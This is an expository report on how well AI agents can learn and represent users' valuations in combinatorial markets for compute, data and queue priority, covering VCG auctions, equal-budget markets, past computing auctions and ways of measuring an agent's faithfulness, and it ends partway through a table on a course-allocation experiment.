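# How faithfully AI agents can elicit and represent user preferences in combinatorial markets

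## Background: markets for bundles and the agents that bid in them

A combinatorial market lets people bid for sets of items, called bundles or packages, as well as for single items. In the usual form, the combinatorial auction, bidders submit offers for the bundles they want, and the auctioneer picks the combination of offers with the highest total value that doesn't sell any item twice. An AI agent bidding for a person or an organisation (the user) first has to find out what the user wants. This is hard because ten items can make 1,023 different bundles, and a bundle may be worth far more or less than the sum of its parts.

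### Why people bid for bundles

Auctioneers were selling bundles before there was a theory of how to do it. *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) describes estate auctions in which the auctioneer takes bids on individual items, then on groups of items, and sells a group whole if the bid for it exceeds the sum of the bids on its items. Combinatorial auctions have since spread to truckload transport, bus routes, industrial procurement and radio spectrum. The motive is much the same in each market, because an item's cost or value to a bidder depends on what else the bidder wins. A trucker's cost of carrying freight in one lane depends on the loads in other lanes. A mobile phone operator may value licences in two neighbouring cities at more than the sum of their separate values, since its customers want to roam between the cities.

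A seller could fix the bundles in advance, but it usually does not know which are best, and the bidders have interests of their own. Before the American spectrum auctions, the long-distance company MCI lobbied for a nationwide licence, which would have shut out the existing mobile operators, while Pacific Bell wanted regional licences that fitted its own plans. Ausubel and Milgrom use this episode in *Ascending Proxy Auctions* to argue that competition among bidders should determine the packaging as well as the price. Such auctions have long been suggested for computing. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* lists computational resources among the suggested uses, along with spectrum licences, pollution permits and landing slots.

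A user's valuation lists the most the user would pay for each bundle. With n items, it has 2^n − 1 entries. Items are complements if the user values them together at more than the sum of their separate values, as with a left shoe and a right shoe. They are substitutes if the user values them together at less than that sum, as with two blocks of computing time for a user with only one job to run. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) uses v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for complements, where S and T are sets with no item in common, and the reverse inequality for substitutes. These inequalities are weak, so items that do not interact count as both. The user's surplus is the value of the bundle won minus the price paid. The efficiency of an allocation is the total value it creates for all bidders, as a share of the highest total possible.

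For example, a small laboratory might want a block of computing time (C), a licence for a dataset (D) and a priority slot (P), which moves its job to the front of the provider's queue. Its valuation would have seven entries.

| Bundle | Value to the laboratory | Sum of the separate values | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 90 | 50 | 40 |
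| CP | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| DP | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| CDP | 120 | 50 | 70 |

Compute and data are strong complements, with a bonus of 40 for having both. Compute and priority carry a bonus of 20. Data and priority carry none, because a place at the front of the queue is useless to a laboratory with nothing to run. The pair bonuses add up to 60, but the full bundle is worth 70 more than the three items valued separately, so the last 10 appears only when a laboratory has all three. An agent that asked about every item and every pair and added up the bonuses would value the full bundle at 110. One that asked only about single items would value it at 50. The priority slot is the worst item to ask about in isolation, because it is worth 0 alone, 20 to a laboratory that already has compute, and 30 to one that has both compute and data.

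### Why a true report can be safe

Even if the laboratory knows all seven numbers, whether it should bid them depends on the payment rule. If winners pay what they bid, a bidder who offers full value gains nothing by winning, so it bids lower, and how much lower depends on its guesses about the other bidders. In 1961, William Vickrey described an auction that removes this incentive. For a single item, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, a bid of 10 beats a bid of 8 and the winner pays 8. Because the winner's own bid has no effect on the price, bidding below one's value can only lose profitable trades, and bidding above it can only win unprofitable ones (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*).

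The version for packages is called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. Each bidder reports a value for every package, the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the total reported value that the other bidders lose because it took part.

The laboratory has two rivals, a hospital that wants only C and values it at 70, and an archive that wants only P and values it at 25. If the laboratory gets everything, the total value is 120. If it gets C and D while the archive gets P, the total is 115. If it gets only D and both rivals win, the total is 105. The auctioneer picks the highest total, so the laboratory wins all three items. Without the laboratory, the rivals would have had 95 between them, and now they get nothing, so it pays 95 and keeps a surplus of 25. If it bid low and reported a value of 100 for the full bundle, the auctioneer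 would give P to the archive, and the laboratory would get C and D for 70 (the 95 the rivals could have had, less the 25 the archive now gets). Its surplus would fall to 20.

In general, the laboratory pays A − O, where A is the highest total value the other bidders could reach if the laboratory wanted nothing, and O is the total they get in the chosen allocation. If the laboratory values its bundle at v, its surplus is v − (A − O), or v + O − A. It cannot influence A, so it wants v + O to be as large as possible. The auctioneer maximises the same sum with the laboratory's reported value in place of v, so the laboratory can do no better than to report the truth. This holds whatever the others bid, so truthful reporting is what economists call a dominant strategy.

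Sellers hardly ever use the rule for packages. Ausubel and Milgrom attribute much of this to the low revenue it can produce. In their example, one bidder would pay $2 billion for a pair of licences and nothing for one alone, while two others would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay zero, because neither win leaves the other participants worse off. If one winner were absent, the rest could still create only $2 billion of value, the same as they create when that winner is present. Such results cannot arise when the goods are substitutes for every bidder, but one bidder with complements, such as the laboratory, is enough to make them possible. The rule is also hard to compute, since finding the best allocation becomes infeasible unless the numbers of bidders and items are small.

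VCG therefore serves mostly as a benchmark. It is useful for judging agents because bidding the true valuation is optimal under VCG, so an agent that bids its estimate of the user's valuation can reduce the user's surplus only if that estimate is wrong.

### Equal budgets for personal agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto propose a market in which personal AI agents would bid for goods much like those in the laboratory. They worry that people will have agents of unequal ability, and cite early negotiation studies in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users. To address this, they propose giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency and auctioning the shared resources that agents need, such as computational power, proprietary datasets, high-priority execution slots, specialised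 tools and model components. Each agent would bid according to how strongly its user wants each option, and the bids would determine prices.

The idea comes from the legal and political philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors with equal purchasing power dividing up an uninhabited island by auction. He judged fairness by the envy test, which a division passes if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle and unspent currency to their own.

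At market-clearing prices, equal budgets prevent envy because a buyer who preferred another's bundle could have bought it with the same money, as *Characterization and Computation of Equilibria for Indivisible Goods* (2015) argues. But such prices need not exist when the goods come in whole units, as the laboratory's do. If two buyers with equal budgets both want a single item, they both demand it at any price they can afford, and neither can buy it at a higher price. *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* (2017) uses this case and notes that a tiny difference in budgets restores an equilibrium. The buyer with slightly less money then gets nothing and presumably still envies the winner, so this fix gives up a little of the protection against envy that equal budgets were meant to provide.

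Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, goes further and denies any conceptual connection between freedom from envy and the auction. Heath also says that Dworkin overlooked how idealised the conditions for the result are. The one-step argument above fits the first objection fairly well, because it relies on equal money and clearing prices, and an auction is only one way to look for such prices.

Tomašev and colleagues caution that equal currency does not guarantee an equal contest, because more capable agents may still bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They add that people who have no agent, or do not want one in the market, would need some other way to be represented. They also discuss the price of fairness, which is the total value that can be lost by choosing a fair division over the most valuable one.

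More importantly for this report, they say that the agents would need "deep understanding", that users would have to give them precise instructions and explicit permission, and that higher bids might require further approval. One of their scenarios suggests how deep that understanding would have to be. Two agents request the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it spends on other requests that matter more to its user. To do this well, an agent has to know what its user thinks of the accommodation and how much this request matters compared with the user's other pending requests.

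Parts of such a market are starting to appear. Agents now have protocols for tools, payment and identity, but as Aldridge observes, none of these determines who gets a scarce resource. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference Auctions* that most major AI providers allocate priority through two or three fixed-price tiers. They designed an auction that would let users bid for their place in the queue instead.

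Their design uses VCG payments, which cause a problem for any scheme with fixed budgets. The proof that truthful bidding is optimal assumes that bidders have no binding budget. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example of how it fails when they do. A bidder values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion, but can bid no more than $1.2 billion. One rival bids $800 million for a single licence, and a second will bid either $1.1 billion or nothing. If the second rival bids nothing, the bidder should offer less than $400 million for a single licence, so that its capped offer for the pair wins. If the second rival bids $1.1 billion, the bidder should offer more than $800 million for a single licence. No single-licence bid is right in both cases, even though the bidder would pay $800 million in either, which is within its budget.

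Harris and colleagues find the same problem when users bid repeatedly. Truthful bidding is best within any one batch of requests, but a user who bids truthfully in every batch may run out of money too early. The researchers therefore add a bidding agent that scales all the user's values by a common factor, which it adjusts over time. The agent deliberately departs from the user's values, but it needs the right values to do so sensibly.

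### From user to agent, and from agent to market

Preferences reach these markets in two stages. The user conveys them to the agent through instructions, answers to questions and past choices, and the agent conveys them to the market through bids.

Auction theory has mostly studied the second channel. In the private-value model, which Cramton and colleagues describe as the benchmark, each bidder knows its own value for every package, so the first channel plays no role. Ausubel and Milgrom's ascending proxy auction involves both channels. The bidder reports preferences to a proxy, which may be software, and the proxy bids over a series of rounds. Whenever its bidder is not among the provisional winners, the proxy makes the bid that ranks highest in the reported preferences among those it has not yet made. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that no coalition of the seller and some of the bidders could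 improve on the final outcome, judged by the reported preferences. They add that the theorem leaves open whether the reported preferences resemble the real ones.

A gap there reduces the user's surplus even under the best payment rule. Suppose the laboratory's agent asks only about single items and bids 40 for C, 10 for D, nothing for P, and the sum of the item bids for every bundle. Against the hospital and the archive, it wins only D, at a price of zero. The laboratory's surplus is 10 instead of a possible 25, and total value falls from 120 to 105, an efficiency of 87.5%. The second channel worked correctly, since the agent truthfully reported the valuation it had.

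The envy test has the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues first state it for users, then offer an alternative in which no agent acting for a user would prefer another's holdings, and the two versions can give different results. Suppose everyone starts with 100 units of currency, each worth one unit of value to its holder, and a rival buys C and D for 70, leaving it with 30. The laboratory's agent thinks the pair is worth 50, so it values the rival's position at 80 and prefers the laboratory's own 100. The laboratory itself values the pair at 90, which makes the rival's position worth 120 to it, so it would much rather have that position than its own.

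These errors can also affect people other than the user. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that nobody can fully specify their preferences over a large set of choices, so agents' choices will inevitably differ somewhat from what people want. At given prices, the user ends up with a worse bundle. If the mistakes also move prices, the prices stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh note that the price distortion disappears in large markets where agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. Those conditions seem hard to meet if many of the agents run on the same few models.

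The user does not have to tell the agent everything, however. With the hospital at 70 and the archive at 25, the laboratory gets its best result as long as its agent knows that the full bundle is worth at least 25 more than C with D, 70 more than D with P, and 95 more than D alone. The exact values of C, P and CP make no difference, provided that an extra item never makes a bundle worth less. But the agent cannot tell beforehand which comparisons will matter, because that depends on the other bids. Twenty items make more than a million bundles. The bidding language, the format in which a market accepts statements about value, also limits what the agent can pass on. In the worst case, an efficient allocation requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. How much must the user tell the agent for its bids to serve the user?

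## Working out what compute, data and priority are worth to a user

Most people want compute, data and a place in the queue only as a means to something else, such as a trained model by Friday or a set of results before a conference deadline. Many will struggle to say what sixteen servers for a week are worth to them. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008) observe in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* that users of shared computing systems rarely have to pay, so many find it hard to value resources in any currency. Instead of asking users to value each bundle, an agent can ask about the task and calculate the values itself.

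Some proposed markets rely on agents to work out what resources are worth to a user. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes agents that turn goals written in ordinary English into structured bids. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform that turns a user's goals and constraints into tasks, which teams of agents compete to carry out.

### From a deadline to a value

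Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example takes on a new job and promises a client a trained model in six days. The client will pay 100, less 15 for each day of delay, and the laboratory can drop the job at no cost. Training takes 40 node-days, where a node is one server. If training speeds up in proportion to the number of nodes, N nodes finish in 40/N days. With a wait of s days before the start, the nodes are worth

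v(N, s) = max(0, 100 − 15 × max(0, s + 40/N − 6)).

The laboratory only has to supply the payment, the deadline and the cost of delay. The agent can combine these with a forecast of the running time to value any number of nodes at any start date.

If the job starts without a wait, four nodes finish it in ten days, which is four days late, and are worth 40. Eight nodes finish it in five days and are worth 100. Two blocks of four nodes are therefore complements, worth 40 each but 100 together. Two blocks of eight are substitutes, because one block already meets the deadline and the second adds nothing. The laboratory doesn't have to work out which blocks are complements or substitutes, since both follow from the deadline.

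The weak point is the forecast. The table shows what happens if training takes 40% longer than the agent expects.

| Nodes | Days, as forecast | Value, as forecast | Days, if 40% longer | Value, if 40% longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 100 | 7 | 85 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 100 | 3.5 | 100 |

The agent would pay up to 40 for four nodes that are useless to the laboratory, and nothing for a second block of eight that is worth 15. Using an average running time also gives the wrong values. If both columns are equally likely, eight nodes are worth 92.5 on average. But their average running time is six days, which just meets the deadline, so an agent using that average would value them at 100. It would value four nodes at 10, when their average value is 20. The agent needs to value the nodes at each of a range of running times, then average those values.

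Other errors come from what the laboratory doesn't tell the agent. The laboratory may own old machines that could finish the job in 12 days, and so earn 10 without renting anything. If it can't combine them with rented nodes, every value in the forecast column is 10 too high. Its researchers may also train every model twice to check that the result wasn't a fluke, and not think to mention it. Both runs would fit into five days on sixteen nodes but not on eight, yet the agent puts no value on the second eight. The laboratory will notice a bad forecast when the job overruns, but it may never notice a missing goal, because the agent's bids are consistent with everything it told the agent.

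### Compute in one piece, data sight unseen

The example treats compute as a simple quantity, but buyers also care about when, where and on which chips they get it. Salmon notes that one bidder may need uninterrupted time while another would pause for somebody with an urgent job, and that a bidder who prefers Nvidia's B200 chips might accept more hours on its older H100s at a slightly lower price. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, point out that processors are probably useless to a team that can't get memory, disk and network capacity in the same place, though it may not care where. An agent can learn most of this by asking whether the job can pause, whether it can run in two locations and which chips its software supports.

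Data is harder to value because its worth depends on contents that the buyer has not seen. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge information without having it, and then has no reason to pay for it. Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be worth 80 to the laboratory or nothing, and the licence costs 30. Buying without inspecting it gives an expected surplus of 10. If the laboratory could look first, it would buy only the good dataset, and the expected surplus would be 25. Inspection is therefore worth 15 to the buyer, but a seller who allows a full inspection risks giving the data away. The seller could offer a sample instead, and an agent could train a small model on it to see whether the results improve, but the agent would still have to guess how far the improvement carries over to the full dataset.

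A second dataset may overlap with the first. Suppose two sellers each offer 10,000 records, 6,000 of which appear in both sets. If value is proportional to the number of distinct records and each set is worth 50 alone, the pair is worth 70. An agent that added the separate values would pay up to 100. A sample from one seller won't reliably reveal the overlap, since it depends on what the other seller has. The laboratory can't correct its agent here either, because it knows no more about the overlap than the agent does.

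### Priority and the other people in the queue

Priority is worth what the delay it avoids would have cost. With a three-day queue, the laboratory's training job would finish two days late on eight nodes, so skipping the queue is worth 30. On sixteen nodes the job would finish on time anyway, so priority is worth nothing. With a one-day queue, priority is worth nothing on eight nodes either. The laboratory can tell its agent what delay costs, but the length of the queue depends on other people.

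Bellagio, one of the two auction systems that AuYoung and colleagues built, sold something very close to priority. It ran on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of more than 800 research machines. With n active users on a machine, each normally received 1/n of the processor's time, and a user who bought all the processor share that Bellagio sold on that machine received 3/(n + 2). A lone user gained nothing, because they already had the whole processor. With four users, the buyer's share rose from a quarter to a half.

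The formula fits a scheduler that counts the buyer as three users. If the scheduler works this way, a rival's purchase also slows the other users' jobs. On a machine with four users, a job that needs one hour of a processor to itself takes four hours if nobody buys the extra share, two if its owner buys it and six if a rival does. The owner should therefore pay for two saved hours if the share would otherwise go unsold, and for four if a rival would otherwise get it.

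This breaks the assumption behind the earlier seven-line valuation, that a bundle has the same value whoever gets the remaining items. To account for such effects, the laboratory would need a value for every way of dividing the goods. With three items and three bidders, there are 64 ways if items can go unsold, compared with eight bundles including the empty one. VCG payments would still make truthful bidding optimal if bidders could report all 64 values, but a bid for a bundle can't express them. An agent can forecast the queue and bid the average value of priority, which is a reasonable approximation, but the bid then reflects the agent's opinion of the rivals as well as the user's preferences.

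### Three computing markets that took package bids

Bellagio opened to PlanetLab's users in February 2005 and closed that summer. A bid could ask for any ten machines at Princeton and any ten at Berkeley for 32 consecutive hours, starting at any time in the next day. Users could buy up to a week ahead in a virtual currency, and the site displayed past prices to help them decide what to bid. Bellagio received 23 bids in total. AuYoung and colleagues explain that users already had a free share of every machine, and that memory or disk bandwidth limited many experiments more than processor time did. An agent that had asked users about their tasks would have learned this and rightly bid nothing for many of them.

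Their other system, Mirage, was the only way to get time on a testbed of 148 wireless sensors at Intel's Berkeley laboratory. In a typical bid, a user offered 99 units of virtual currency for any 64 sensors of one type with temperature and humidity readings, for four consecutive hours within the next day. A user testing an algorithm at scale on 64 sensors had no use for eight. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) reports 322 bids from 11 research projects in the first four months. Prices rose exponentially as conference deadlines approached, as one would expect if deadlines make compute valuable. About 10% of bids were too urgent to wait for the hourly auction.

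Bids per sensor-hour in Mirage ranged over more than four orders of magnitude. This range partly reflects widely varying valuations, as Ng and colleagues infer, but some of the low bids must reflect a lack of competition rather than an unimportant experiment. Mirage charged winners what they bid and at first displayed all outstanding bids, and one user would often bid 1 or 2 units when nobody else was bidding.

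Other users changed the shape of their bids. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead, and near a deadline all of it was taken. New time came up for sale one hour at a time, so a request for 16 hours would fit before a request for 32 hours could, whatever the prices. Users responded by asking for less and less, until the winning bids were for two hours. When the operators fixed this, another user found a way to exploit the auction's habit of filling the schedule in order of price per sensor-hour. A rival had bid 1,590 for 97 sensors over 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. The user wanted the same 97 for four hours, and split the request into three:

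| Sensors | Hours | Bid | Bid per sensor-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |

The bid for 40 sensors beat the rival's. Everyone else wanted all 97, so nobody could use the remaining 57, and the user got those for 6 units. The average price was 0.35 per sensor-hour, well below the rival's offer. An agent that tried to learn this user's preferences from past bids would conclude that 33 sensors were worth 1 unit.

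Google's internal market, which Stokely and colleagues describe from around 2009, went further in deriving bids from tasks. Engineering teams received budgets and traded processors, memory and disk in the company's clusters. A team first stated its needs in terms of Google's storage services, and the platform calculated the processors, memory and disk required and showed their current prices. The team then entered the most it would pay. It could list several acceptable bundles, for instance in different clusters, with one maximum price for all of them. Software raised the price of any resource in excess demand and picked each team's cheapest acceptable bundle, until demand no longer exceeded supply. With around 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes.

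Over six auctions, some large teams sold their space in crowded clusters and moved to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay, because reconfiguring their software would have taken engineering time. The value of avoiding that work came from the task, and the operator could not have known it.

The bids themselves were less informative. In the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.92% to 0.25% and then to 0.09%. Stokely and colleagues attribute the narrowing to growing familiarity with market prices. If those bids had been true maximum values, half the winners in the last auction would have dropped out if the price had risen by a tenth of a percent, which is hard to believe of teams with real moving costs. Google's platform had translated the teams' needs into quantities but left the teams to name a price, and most of them probably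 watched the provisional prices and bid close to them.

### Buying compute in 2026

The public market still works very differently from these experiments. In 2025, by Salmon's account, an AI company's chief operating officer would call Amazon Web Services or the cloud provider CoreWeave for a price, which made it hard to compare several acceptable configurations. A year later, more than 300 providers sold capacity on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A team that needed 128 H100s for six weeks had to negotiate with several of them and might pay for capacity it didn't use, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity was sold out across all GPU types in early 2026 and that customers kept what they had despite rising prices.

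Auctions for compute have begun to appear. In August, Fluence (2026) launched one in which providers compete to supply the cluster a buyer asks for. In July, the start-up Computable took sealed bids for GPU nodes from August to January (*Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need*, 2026). Each bid named a number of nodes, the weeks wanted and a price, and winners paid what they bid. This comes close to a package bid, but Computable does not state publicly whether a bidder who asked for seven weeks could be given only four. The laboratory's training job is worth nothing half finished, so that rule would matter more to the laboratory than the price.

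The most ambitious plan is from Auctionomics, an auction-design firm co-founded by Paul Milgrom, and OneChronos, which operates financial exchanges. In July 2025 they announced a compute market based on combinatorial auctions, in which participants would "eventually" bid on bundles of computing capacity, power and energy storage. Their list of goods leaves out data and priority, and there was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026.

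Other firms are working on ways to hedge or resell compute. The exchange operator CME has proposed futures contracts on GPU rental prices, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or about a month's use of one chip. Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reports that CME had hoped to start in early October, but the regulator extended its review to 9 November. The contracts settle in cash, so they protect a buyer against a price rise without delivering any machines. In EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026), Jasper Zhang, who runs the compute marketplace Hyperbolic, argues that a company can hedge this way and still pay for machines it no longer needs, and he wants companies to be able to resell them. Computable already offers to buy back unused hours. Resale makes a bad forecast of running time less costly, because spare nodes are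 worth their resale price instead of nothing, but the agent then has to forecast market prices as well as the user's needs.

Priority is mostly sold in the fixed-price tiers that Harris and colleagues described. A posted price makes the agent's job easier, because the agent only has to decide whether the time saved is worth more than the price. But it still has to guess how long the queue would be without the upgrade.

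No public market appears to take package bids for compute, data and priority together, so for now an agent that has worked out the value of the whole package must buy the parts separately. In the earlier example, compute was worth 40 to the laboratory without the dataset and 90 with it. An agent that pays 60 for the compute and then fails to get the dataset loses the laboratory 20, even though it had every value right.

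## Measuring how faithfully an agent represents its user

The result of one auction is a poor guide to how well an agent represents its user. The laboratory lost money when it bought compute and then failed to get the dataset, even though its agent had every value right. A user can also do well with an agent that has most of the values wrong, if the other bids happen to be far from the agent's. Four measures are better defined: the error in the agent's bundle values, its agreement with the user's own choices, the user's regret, and the efficiency of the market.

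### What each measure captures

The simplest measure is the average gap between the agent's value for each bundle and the user's. It weights every bundle equally, although most have no chance of affecting the market's outcome. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated students choosing course schedules, therefore measured the error separately for each student's top tenth of schedules. A model trained on the students' own error-prone ratings was off by 46 points on average over all schedules and by 51 points over the top tenth.

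Soumalias and colleagues also ignore any constant that a model adds to every value. A student has to take some schedule, and adding 30 points to the value of every schedule doesn't change which is best. In an auction, however, the user can also win nothing, so an agent that adds 30 to the value of every bundle but still counts winning nothing as zero may pay up to 30 too much.

Agreement with choices is easier to measure, since the user doesn't have to name any numbers. The user picks the better of two bundles, and the tester counts how often the agent gives that bundle the higher value. (Soumalias and colleagues score a language model this way when it answers for a student.) But if the bundles have no prices, an agent could double all of the user's values and still agree with every choice.

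A high rate of agreement may also mean little if the questions are easy. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent had to predict how likely a user was to delegate a task to it. In one version of the test, its predictions were close enough 66.7% of the time, while giving the best single answer every time would have scored 73.0%. The gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the agent did better than a fixed guess.

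Regret measures what the agent's errors cost the user. If S(b) is the user's surplus, counted at the user's true values, when the agent bids the valuation b, then

regret = S(true valuation) − S(agent's valuation).

Regret depends on what the rivals bid, so a tester has to average it over many possible rivals or look for the worst case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines both versions, each as a share of the utility at stake. Auction designers also use "regret" to mean the amount a bidder could gain by misreporting, as in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026). That kind of regret is a fault in the auction's rules and is unrelated to how well an agent knows its user.

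An agent can also lose surplus for reasons other than a wrong valuation. *The Confidence Game* splits an agent's forgone payoff into the part caused by a wrong model of the user and the part caused by not acting on that model. An agent that knows the full bundle is worth 120 and bids 90 anyway has the second problem, and asking the user more questions won't fix it.

Market efficiency counts everyone's value, so it includes the harm that an agent's errors do to other people. Under VCG payments, though, it often adds no information beyond regret. The user's surplus is the total value of the allocation minus an amount that the user's bid can't change, so if rivals bid truthfully, an error that lowers total value lowers the user's surplus by the same amount. Because efficiency is a percentage of the whole market's value, a loss of 20 in a market worth 10,000 lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points,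 even if the 20 was one user's entire surplus.

### Three wrong valuations and one rival

Suppose the laboratory, which values the full set of compute, data and priority at 120, faces one rival who wants only the full set. The winner pays the losing bid. Three agents might bid for the laboratory. The first has asked about single items and pairs, and estimates the full set's value at 110. The second has asked only about single items, and estimates it at 50. The third overstates every value by a quarter, which keeps the proportions right but puts the full set at 150.

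| Agent's value for the full set | Average error over seven bundles | Pairs of bundles ranked correctly | Regret, rival at 100 | Regret, rival at 130 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 1.4 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 18.6 | 18 of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 150 | 11.8 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 10 |

(Seven bundles make 21 pairs, but the laboratory is indifferent between data alone and data with priority, which leaves 20.)

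With the rival at 100, the laboratory wins and pays 100 whether its agent reports 110 or 120. A report of 50 loses the set, which costs the laboratory its surplus of 20 and cuts total value from 120 to 100, an efficiency of 83%. With the rival at 130, the laboratory should lose, so the report of 50 does no harm even though it is the least accurate. A report of 150 wins at a price of 130, which leaves the laboratory 10 worse off than losing and reduces total value from 130 to 120, an efficiency of 92%.

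So an agent that overpays scores 100% on the ranking test, and one that loses the laboratory everything it could have won scores 90%. Average error is a better measure here, but it can't distinguish auctions where an error is harmless from those where it is expensive.

Errors in an agent's report matter when they change the price, as well as when they change the winner. When the rival wins at 130, it pays the laboratory's bid, so if the agent reports 110 instead of 120, the seller receives 10 less, although neither the laboratory's regret nor efficiency changes. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, as they did in Mirage, the agent that reports 150 would pay 150 for a set worth 120, even against the rival at 100.

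Regret and efficiency loss can differ when the rival's agent also misstates its user's value. Suppose the rival values the set at 100 but its agent bids 115, while the laboratory's agent bids 110. The rival wins, and total value falls by 20. A correct bid of 120 would have won the set for the laboratory at 115, so the laboratory's regret is only 5. The rival pays 110 for something worth 100 to it, so its regret is 10. An efficiency figure would show the loss of 20 but not whose agent caused it.

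A tester who doesn't know the rival's value can average over the possibilities. If that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, the average regret in this example is the square of the error divided by 400. It comes to 0.25 for the report of 110, 2.25 for the report of 150 and 12.25 for the report of 50. The error is squared because a larger error is more likely to change the winner and also causes more regret when it does. An error of 70 therefore causes 49 times as much average regret as an error of 10. An agent with limited time to ask questions loses very little by forgoing the last few units of accuracy.

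Accurate values do limit regret. At fixed prices, if an agent's value for every bundle is within 5 of the truth, its user loses at most 10. The worst case occurs when the agent overvalues the bundle it picks by 5 and undervalues the best one by 5. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* has a similar result for an agent that learns how much weight a person puts on each feature of an option.

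Low regret on one set of options, however, doesn't generally carry over to another, and doesn't show that anyone has learned the underlying preferences (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026). For example, the agent that reports 50 would show no regret if it were tested only against rivals at 130.

The measures also give conflicting results when real people do the reporting. Hakimov and Khanna (2025), in *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, gave 810 students at Wuhan University formulas that determined how much each student should like 27 university places, which differed in university, subject and tuition level. Two groups stated their preferences one attribute at a time. One could also weight the attributes, while the other had to accept a fixed order of importance.

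The students who set weights ranked 42% of all pairs of places in the wrong order, compared with 39% for the others. But they got the best place still available slightly more often (49.9% versus 47.8%) and lost slightly less of the achievable payoff (8.6% versus 9.1%). The differences are small, but a designer who looked only at the full rankings would have chosen the other format.

### Checking reports against real choices

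Hakimov and Khanna could score the reports exactly because they had assigned the preferences themselves. With real users, there is no record of the true valuation to score against. In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2016) dealt with this by asking people to choose between pairs of bundles and treating those choices as the truth.

The subjects were 132 MBA students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, in eight sessions in late 2011. Each student assembled a five-course schedule from 25 real course sections, which allows about 50,000 schedules. Each section had only three to five seats. The students did this once with a version of the school's existing auction, in which they bid points for individual courses, and once with a new mechanism.

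The new mechanism resembles the equal-budget market that Tomašev and colleagues propose for AI agents. Students report their preferences, and a computer gives each of them almost the same budget of points. It then looks for prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, and buys each student the best schedule within their budget. The computer is in effect the student's agent, and it chooses using only the preferences the student reported.

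The students had ten minutes to report their preferences to the computer. They gave each course they wanted a value from 1 to 100, and could add a bonus or penalty for any pair of courses. The computer added these numbers to value every schedule. At any point, students could view their ten highest-valued schedules and change the values if the list looked wrong. Few students reported complements or substitutes. They made about one pair adjustment on average, and the median student made none.

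Afterwards, each student compared up to 19 pairs of schedules, picking the better one in each and saying whether the preference was slight, ordinary or strong. Some pairs consisted of the schedules the student had got from the two mechanisms. Others matched the student's schedule with a classmate's, or with the one the student would have got with a somewhat larger or smaller budget. These questions were well chosen, since many of these schedules were ones the student might have got if prices or reports had been slightly different.

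The reported values contradicted the student's choice in 15.6% of 1,661 comparisons, and in 7.9% of those where the student had a strong preference. Three quarters of the students had at least one contradiction, but most contradictions were small. In the median case, the schedule the student didn't choose came out ahead by 38 points, or about 13% of its value. Contradictions of more than 100 points made up only 2.4% of all comparisons.

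Students found it easier to put courses in order than to say how much better one was than another. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when a comparison depended on the sizes of the values than when the order of the courses was enough to settle it. Some of that gap must exist because comparisons that order alone can settle are easier. There was weaker evidence that the reports were inaccurate when students had preferences the tool could not express, such as wanting a schedule without long gaps between classes.

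These errors made a large difference to how well the new mechanism seemed to work:

| Number of students (of 132) | Judged by reported values | Judged by choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred their schedule from the new mechanism | 79 | 56 |
| Preferred their schedule from the old auction | 35 | 42 |
| Got the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Had no clear preference | 1 | 17 |
| Envied a classmate's schedule under at least one mechanism | 39 | 67 |

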